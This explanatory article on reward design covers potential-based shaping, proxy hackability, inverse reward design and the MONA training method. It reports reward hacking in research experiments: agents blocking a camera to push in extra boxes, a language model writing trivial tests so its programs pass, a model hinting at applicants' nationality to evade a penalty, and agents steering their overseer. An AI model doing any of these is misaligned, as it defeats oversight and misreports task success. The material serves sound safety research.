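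If the coin respawns, the potentials don't solve the problem. Every episode has the same total as before, so in an episode of 51 steps or more, the best policy is still to stay on the left collecting coins. Potential-based shaping preserves the policy that is optimal under the game's original rewards, even if that policy never finishes the game.

Potential-based shaping can prevent the agent from farming the coin only if the designer added the coin's reward. The designer could then replace that reward with a potential of 1 on the coin's square. The agent would earn a point for reaching the square, lose it on leaving, and earn nothing for waiting there, however often the coin came back.

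The exit has a potential of 0 because the intermediate rewards cancel out only if every way of ending the episode leaves the agent with the same potential, usually zero. Suppose the designer doubles the potentials on the path and forgets to reset the potential when time runs out. An agent that stops one square short of the exit then keeps 16 points, while an agent that finishes loses those 16 and ends up with 10.

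Researchers disagree about how to handle the potential when a time limit cuts an episode off. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) sets it to zero whenever an episode is cut off. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave it unchanged because the game hasn't ended. As with bootstrapping, the right choice depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. The choice mattered little in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, because after 324 steps with a γ of 0.99, discounting shrinks the leftover potential to about 4% of its original value.

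### Why a safe reward may not help

The theorem describes the best policy, which a learner may never find. Shaping changes the return by the same amount for every policy, including random play, so some learners gain nothing from it. GORP, the simple learner used to define the effective horizon, judges an action by the total reward of episodes that it finishes with random moves. At the fork, these totals are the same with and without potentials, because an agent that turns right and then makes a fatal mistake loses all the potential it has collected.

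In the earlier example that spread the exit's points along the route, the agent kept 2 points for each correct move even if it later failed, and GORP solved the game easily. That reward helped more because it changed the agent's incentives. If the agent could have gone back and repeated a correct move, it could also have collected the same points repeatedly.

Potentials do help learners that update their estimates after each step. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that such a learner makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates are set to the potentials. At the fork, shaping therefore has the same effect as giving the agent initial estimates of 0 at the start, 2 one square to the right, 4 on the next square, and so on, which it then corrects through experience.

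Even ideal intermediate rewards can fail if they don't suit the agent's initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko used the true value of each state as its potential on a 25-by-25 grid, so every correct move earned a shaped reward of zero and every wrong move earned less. Initial estimates of 0.01 worked well, but when they were all −1 or 1, the agent still hadn't learned the task reliably after 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too low, the first move the agent tries looks better than the untried ones, even if it's wrong. If they start too high, the agent has to try every move, perhaps several times.

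It's hard to control the initial estimates of a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to all the potentials except those at the end of an episode. This leaves the best policy unchanged and can correct the mismatch, but it also changes the reward for ending an episode. In one version of the grid, where the agent lost a point for every step, the best constant gave it a large reward for ending the episode anywhere. In some runs, the agent then got stuck returning to a place where an earlier episode had happened to run out of time.

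The choice of potential matters too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two measures of distance to the goal, one in a straight line and the other along the shortest path around obstacles. They ran ten agents for each combination of shaping reward and field of view. On the grid with lava, the results were:

| Shaping reward | Final success, 7×7 view | Early deaths, 7×7 view | Final success, 5×5 view | Early deaths, 5×5 view |
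|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 23% | 71% | 19% |
| Straight-line distance | 61% | 53% | 71% | 58% |
| Shortest-path distance | 93% | 29% | 89% | 43% |

"Early deaths" are the share of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps that ended in lava. Agents with the shortest-path potential also learned faster than agents without shaping, though the difference was barely statistically significant with the larger view. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit. Agents without shaping mostly failed because they couldn't find the gap. The shortest path leads through the gap, while a straight line often leads into the lava.

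Both potentials made early deaths more common because they were negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where they were zero. With the straight-line potential, an agent that stepped into the lava halfway along therefore gained about 0.5 points of shaping reward, compared with at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Finishing is still the better policy, because it earns the same shaping total plus the reward for the goal, but an untrained agent has not yet learned this.

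Shaping also caused an unexplained failure. On the grid with a wall, three of the ten agents with the smaller view and the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task, although all ten agents without shaping did. The cause seemed to be that, in the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time had a higher undiscounted total reward than episodes that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar then added a constant to the potential to make reaching the goal give the higher total, but two of ten agents still never learned. The experiments show that these problems can happen, but they used small grids and a single PPO configuration, so they don't establish how often.

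Researchers have extended the theorem to potentials that change during training and to episodes of fixed length, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). The paper also reports that a later method for converting other rewards into potential-based ones turned out to change the optimal policy. The researchers who discovered this proposed gradually reducing the shaping reward to zero during training, so that the agent finishes training on the original reward.

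### Treating a means as an end

A good potential estimates a state's value, which is the reward the agent can expect from that state onward. Designers sometimes make the mistake of giving the agent this value directly, as a reward for being in a promising state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small amount of such reward can be disastrous.

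The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state that earns nothing. From there it can try to move to an instrumental state, which it must pass through to reach the goal, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability ε. It can stay in the instrumental state indefinitely, losing 1 point per step. When it moves on, it reaches the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The measure of success is the average reward per step over an endless run.

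Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on needs about 102 steps per round and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose that, to encourage progress, the designer gives the agent 5 points for each step in the instrumental state instead of subtracting 1. Moving on then earns 105 points per round, or 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. The agent will stay there, so its true average reward will be −1, the lowest possible. Even a reward of 1 point per step, a hundredth of the reward for the goal, would be enough to keep it there.

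Marklund and colleagues measure the mistake by writing the proxy reward as a mixture of the true reward r and the value V:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck once β is slightly over 0.02. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β above zero, it also gets stuck if M is large enough and ε small enough.

The same values would be harmless as potentials. With γ = 1, an agent would gain about 97 points of shaping reward when it entered the instrumental state, receive nothing more for staying, and lose those points when it returned to the common state. The danger comes from rewarding the agent at every step for being in a promising position, when it should be rewarded only for improving its position.

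The example is vulnerable because the agent can rarely reach the goal but can easily stay in a promising state that earns little true reward. Similar conditions allow farming in games, where finishing often ends the episode.

Marklund and colleagues argue that learned rewards are especially prone to this mistake. In a common method, people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a network learns a reward that explains their choices. The method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip, but a person may prefer a clip because of where it is heading. If people choose in this way between single moves from the same state, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value V plus a constant. (That reward would be fine for an agent that considers only its next move, which is part of the case for using approval as a reward.)

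In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward learned partly from human preferences, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. A video shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which fits the explanation. The evidence is less clear in Private Eye, where the agent moved back and forth below a window instead of catching the suspect inside. The agent seems to have received learned reward for *almost* catching the suspect, which Marklund and colleagues consider a separate problem.

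Their proof covers only the three-state example, and they doubt that real learned rewards are exact mixtures of reward and value. The proof shows that a small error can cause complete failure, but not how often this happens in real games.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy reward can be simpler than the intended task but still safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and improving the agent's proxy return can never lower its true return.

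Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom gives no reward for the kitchen, but it is unhackable provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because it never ranks cleaning one room above cleaning two.

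This safety disappears if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and never cleans any other room. Another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first scores higher on the two-room proxy (0.6 against 0.5) but lower on the true reward (0.6 against 1.5).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return, which makes that reward useless for training. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second condition, but the theorem allows both.) Potential-based shaping meets the first condition because it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

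A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best and worst policies. Under each reward, any other policy is then as good as some gamble between those two. Say a policy matches a gamble with a 40% chance of the best policy under the proxy, but a 60% chance under the true reward. A gamble with a 50% chance is then better than this policy under the proxy but worse under the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. To avoid this, every policy must have the same odds under both rewards, which means the two rewards rank all policies identically.

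Limiting the agent to a finite set of policies makes other unhackable proxies possible. If the game has finitely many states and actions, the set of all policies that make no random choices is finite, so it qualifies. Suppose the agent at the fork with a single coin has only three policies: always go left, always go right or always stand still. The game score is then an unhackable proxy for finishing, because going right earns the highest score and is the only policy that finishes. But the result guarantees only that some unhackable proxies exist, so a given proxy may still be hackable. For example, if the coin respawns and the episode is long, the game score is hackable even with these three policies.

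The result for random policies still holds if the designer considers only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. Both sets contain a continuous range of policies, so the two rewards can rank some of them differently.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, since a tiny disagreement counts as much as a large one. As noted earlier, hackability alone also doesn't predict how training will turn out. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that a proxy is safe by design, but it is weak evidence that a particular agent will fail. The researchers suggest limiting the available policies or how hard the agent optimises the proxy, and testing the trained policy before using it.

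### Different rewards for limited agents

Despite these results, *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gives a reason to reward more than the final goal. It treats the reward as something to choose, and judges it by how well an agent trained on it performs by the designer's own measure. Marklund and colleagues note that rewards chosen this way often favor means as well as ends, because this speeds up learning. Biologists similarly explain why animals desire food and play, which are only indirectly related to genetic fitness.

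Sorg, Singh and Lewis explicitly linked reward design to agents' limits in 2010. An agent with unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge does best if its reward matches the designer's goal, but one that can't plan far ahead may do better with a different reward that compensates for this weakness. For example, the potentials at the fork get a three-step planner to the exit without changing the best policy.

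Sometimes the most effective reward does change the best policy. Suppose a weak agent survives the route to the exit only one time in twenty. If the designer cares about points, sending this agent right earns 0.5 points on average, while sending it left for the single coin earns 1. A reward that steers the agent left therefore scores higher. For a strong agent that always survives, the same reward would lower the score from 10 points to 1. The teams whose NetHack agents camped near the top of the dungeon faced a similar choice.

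A reward designed for a weak agent can therefore become harmful as the agent improves. Potential-based shaping avoids this risk because it leaves the best policy unchanged however capable the agent becomes, but it can't compensate for every weakness in the agent. It makes sense to retest any other reward whenever the agent gets a larger network, more training or a longer planning horizon.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

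Another approach has the agent take into account that the designer's reward may be wrong. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. A designer usually writes a reward with particular environments in mind and checks that it produces good behaviour there. The reward is therefore strong evidence of what the designer wants in those environments, but may be a poor guide to situations the designer never considered.

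The method uses Bayes' rule. For each possible true reward, the agent estimates how likely the designer would have been to write the reward it received:

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{written}) \propto P(\text{written}\mid\text{true})\,P(\text{true})$$

A designer is more likely to write a given reward if the behaviour it produces in the original environment scores well under the true reward. The likelihood grows exponentially with that score, which allows for some mistakes by the designer.

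Suppose a designer tests the fork with a coin that appears once, and writes a reward of 1 for the coin and 10 for the exit. The agent initially assigns equal probability to three possible goals: the designer wants exactly these points, wants only the exit, or values the coin at 20. The written reward sends the agent right, which is best under the first two goals but poor under the third. Assume the probability of writing a reward is proportional to e raised to the score its behavior earns under the designer's true goal, and that the only alternative was a reward that sends the agent left. A designer with the third goal would then have written this reward only about once in 22,000 times. The agent can practically rule that goal out, but the other two remain about equally likely.

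Now the agent plays a version in which the coin respawns and the episode lasts 150 steps. Staying on the left collects 30 coins, which are worth 30 points if the designer wants points and nothing if the designer wants only the exit. Going right is worth 10 in either case. An agent that considers the two goals equally likely and maximises expected reward still goes left, because an even chance of 30 points is worth 15. An agent that chooses the action with the best worst case goes right. To get the agent to the exit, the designer therefore has to make it cautious as well as uncertain about the goal.

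The method also depends on the list of possible goals. If "only the exit matters" isn't on the list, the agent won't consider it, however cautious it is. The method also assumes that the written reward worked reasonably well where the designer tested it. In CoastRunners, the score failed in the same game OpenAI used to train the agent. If the agent assumed that OpenAI had checked the score in that game, it would treat the circling as evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

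## Making agents short-sighted on purpose

Many of the repairs described so far began when someone noticed an agent earning points in a bad way. OpenAI could see the boat circling, but a designer may not recognise a bad plan that unfolds over many steps, especially if the agent is better at the task than the designer. Some researchers therefore propose limiting how far ahead training teaches an agent to look. At the fork, a short-sighted agent takes the coin because the exit's reward comes too late to influence it. For the same reason, it has no incentive to take actions that are rewarded only much later, including ones its designer would object to.

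*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The method tries to prevent reward hacking that takes several actions, but not hacking that takes only one. In the multi-step kind, at least two actions are necessary and none is enough alone. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then do what the sensor would have caught.

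### Approval in place of later rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by the return, which includes all the rewards that follow:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

MONA judges it by two numbers, both of which belong to the current step:

$$G_{\text{MONA}} = r^I_1 + r^A_1$$

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward from the environment, and rᴬ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person, a network trained on people's ratings or a hand-written program. It may use any information about the task except what actually happened after the action. The training algorithm treats each step as a separate episode, so later rewards never reinforce earlier actions.

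Without the approval, this is the same as setting the discount factor to 0, and the agent at the fork takes the coin. Suppose the overseer wants the agent to leave, and gives 10 points of approval for each step towards the exit and none for any other move. Turning right is then worth 10 and turning left is worth 1, so the agent turns right, even if the coin respawns forever, because it doesn't count later coins. The approval must outweigh the immediate reward, though. If the overseer gave only half a point for turning right, the agent would still take the coin.

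### How approval differs from shaping

Approval is a kind of shaping reward because it gives the agent information about the future at the current step. Let V(s) be the overseer's estimate of how many points the agent will earn from state s onward. If the overseer uses this estimate as its approval, an action that leads from s to s′ is worth r + V(s′) under MONA. With V as the potential and γ = 1, potential-based shaping gives r + V(s′) − V(s). Since V(s) is the same for every action available from s, an agent that considers only the current step would make the same choice under both.

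The two methods differ in how training treats later rewards. With potential-based shaping, the potentials cancel over the episode, so a good learner still goes left if the coin respawns and the episode is long. Under MONA, the overseer's judgement doesn't cancel out, and the agent goes right.

That makes the overseer's mistakes more serious. An agent with a poor potential can eventually learn from the game's rewards that it was misleading, but a MONA agent never gets that correction. Conversely, the approvals in the fork example would be unsafe in ordinary training. An agent that could move freely along the path could step back and forth to collect 10 points repeatedly, much as the bicycle earned reward by riding in circles. A MONA agent gains nothing by stepping back, because that step gets no credit for the next approval.

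### The camera and the boxes

One of the three tests of MONA is a grid game adapted from a thought experiment in Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015). A robot earns points for pushing boxes into a hole and loses a tiny amount for each step. Its designers want only one box in the hole, and they use a camera to check. Armstrong later programmed the game and reported in *Toy model of the AI control problem* that the robot's behaviour changed with its planning depth. At depth 20, it found the most efficient plan, which was to block the camera and push in every box.

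Farquhar and colleagues used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a limit of 50 steps. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The second box is worth 1 point and the extra steps lose at most 0.5, so the agent always scores higher by blocking the camera first if there is time.

For the approval, the researchers computed a policy that does the task as intended and used the score it would go on to earn from each state. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward and, by this estimate, only delays the finish. Final results for agents trained with PPO, averaged over ten runs of each method, were:

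| Outcome | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushed in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Failed | 0.7% | 0.1% |

These percentages come from Heath (2026), *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath reran a simpler version of the experiment that uses a table of values, but took the PPO figures from data the original researchers had released. The PPO figures therefore confirm what the released data contain, but are not an independent replication.

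Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA had succeeded only because its agents never came across the camera trick. They started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA replaced this behaviour with the intended one in about as many steps as it needed to learn the game from scratch. The method therefore changes the agent's incentives as well as what it happens to try.

However, the overseer in this game is unusually good because it already has a complete solution. The test shows that a short-sighted agent can safely follow such an overseer, but not that people could give equally good approval in a harder game.

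### Two tests with language models

The other tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on tasks with two steps. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first.

In the coding task, the model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program, earning more reward the more of those tests the program passes. The reward for writing the tests depends on whether they are correct, but not on how thorough they are. Ordinary training taught the model to write very easy tests and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA wrote programs that did worse on its own tests but better on tests the researchers had kept back. In all ten runs of each method, the researchers told the model in the prompt that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise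 too good at these problems for training to improve it.

In the loan task, the model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. The researchers wanted it to ignore the applicant's nationality, but they built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

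The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored higher because it had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, which almost never triggered the penalty. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the hinting. When the researchers accidentally reversed its sign in one experiment, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, they got almost the same result. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post, suggests that earlier safety training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly.

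These experiments give good evidence that cutting the link between steps can prevent multi-step reward hacking, but they don't show how common such hacking is, because the researchers designed the tasks to produce it. In early versions of the coding task, the model tried it so rarely that both training methods produced acceptable behaviour. An additional test, with two agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive because agents trained the ordinary way never settled on the collusion the researchers had expected.

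### Keeping outcomes out of the approval

Short-sighted training can fail when the overseer checks what an action leads to before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the copy's score as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries that steered the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. The agent was still optimising a single step, but the approval for that step now depended on the later outcome.

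Likewise, an overseer at the fork who let the agent turn left, counted 30 coins over 150 steps and based approval on that count would teach it to turn left. At the extreme, if the overseer plays out every episode and gives the actual return as approval, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Farquhar and colleagues say the safest overseer approves only actions that would help the overseer itself complete the task. But they expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. This allows more ambitious plans, since people can often judge a plan they couldn't have come up with.

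The researchers' advice is less clear about forecasts from others, such as prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback* (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, 2025), a post introducing the method, lists prediction markets as an acceptable basis for approval. The paper allows them but warns that traders might foresee a high score without pointing out that the agent would get it in an unwanted way. The follow-up post rules them out. Ruling them out seems right for a game with a faulty score, because a market that predicts the score perfectly would be no safer than the score itself.

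Heath tested approval from an imperfect source in the camera game. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended play and how likely it was to belong to the camera trick, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes and apparently failed at both in the rest. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each configuration once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that can barely play has little opportunity to cheat. The result therefore doesn't show whether learned approval stays safe once an agent becomes competent.

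### What the overseer cannot foresee

An agent that depends on an overseer's foresight may never learn a plan that the overseer can't appreciate. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would have had difficulty finding this move, because an overseer would probably not have approved it.

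Short-sightedness can limit a MONA agent less than it seems to. If the overseer's approval of an action equals the score that the best possible policy would go on to earn, the agent plays optimally. If approval equals the score that a human expert would go on to earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. At each step it takes the action that would be best if the expert played the rest of the game, which may be better than the expert's own choice. Both results assume that the overseer's estimates are exact.

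A designer can also compromise by letting the agent count rewards from the next few steps and using approval for everything after that. In the camera game, a longer horizon made agents better at the task but also more likely to block the camera. Agents needed a longer horizon to play well when the approval was noisier, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon let them play well and leave the camera alone. In a version of the game where blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could safely look further ahead. In practice, a designer won't know the length of the shortest harmful plan.

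A longer horizon does not always bring a higher score. In one small example from the paper, an agent that considers one step earns 91 points, while an agent that considers two steps loses 91. The short-sighted agent happens to prefer the path that is best in the long run.

The sacrifice is more worthwhile the less the designer trusts the reward. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so there is little reason to give up an unexpected winning move, but in CoastRunners the unexpected plan was the problem. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, preferring closer monitoring. They intended it for future systems whose bad plans people might not be able to detect, and for special cases in which even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable.

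### Gaming the approval

Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good. In the coding task, agents sometimes wrote programs that recognised the tests instead of solving the problem. This takes only one step, so MONA did nothing to prevent it, but a penalty for long programs removed the incentive.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that single actions are easier to judge than long plans and can do less damage, if the designer keeps the steps small. A commenter on the introductory post asked whether an agent trained this way to use a computer would simply learn to please its judges. Shah answered that an overseer who mistakenly approves a click on the wrong link can approve going back at the next step, and he recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. This is a reasonable answer for a weak agent making ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't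 address an agent that could reliably persuade its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA needs to be used with methods that help people evaluate individual actions.

Some of those methods may conflict with MONA. Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 showing human raters a simulation of the results of an AI system's advice, so that the system can't earn approval through flattery. This addresses a single-step problem, but it does so by making approval depend on outcomes, and that dependence allowed multi-step reward hacking to return in the loan task.

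### Far-sighted behaviour from short-sighted training

An agent trained on short-term reward may still plan ahead. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs because they learned from text by people who were planning ahead. Richard Ngo argued against short-sighted training in 2020 partly because an agent might learn to pursue goals of its own while it runs. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this could happen. MONA removes an incentive for long-term plans but doesn't forbid them, and the follow-up post says that it doesn't directly address goal misgeneralisation.

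The rest of the training process can also restore the missing incentive. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with a small game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
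|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a whole point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With γ = 0, the agent should defect, which is the intended behaviour here because the experiment tests whether the agent is really short-sighted.

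Agents trained with a standard algorithm and γ = 0 almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards and γ stayed the same, but many agents cooperated when populations were large and replacement was frequent. Agents that cooperate tend to have higher rewards when the outer loop compares them, so it copies them, even though the inner algorithm never gives cooperation credit for the point it earns later.

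An agent with γ = 0 can learn to cooperate even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, in this setup, and the agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. Because it usually repeated its previous choice, its estimates for cooperation included rewards that came from having cooperated before. This evidence is weaker because it depended on the researchers giving the agent a particular starting state and an artificial first memory. Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect.

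Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by moving agents between copies of the game, so that a different agent received the benefit of each cooperative choice. Cooperation fell to near its original level, although it still reached 20% in some small populations. In a simulated news service, the outer loop selected programs by how well they predicted which articles users would click. Selection made the predictions more accurate, but it also made the users' interests change faster and further, and the same remedy, moving the programs between groups of users, did little to prevent this.

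Developers who use MONA could accidentally create an outer loop. Suppose a developer trains 20 short-sighted agents at the fork with a respawning coin, and one turns left because of an accident in training. In a 150-step episode, it scores 30 while the others score 10. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring agent and trains the next generation from it, selection favors the long-term coin collecting that MONA was meant to discourage. To avoid this, the developer would have to choose between agents without using the score, for example by watching how they play.
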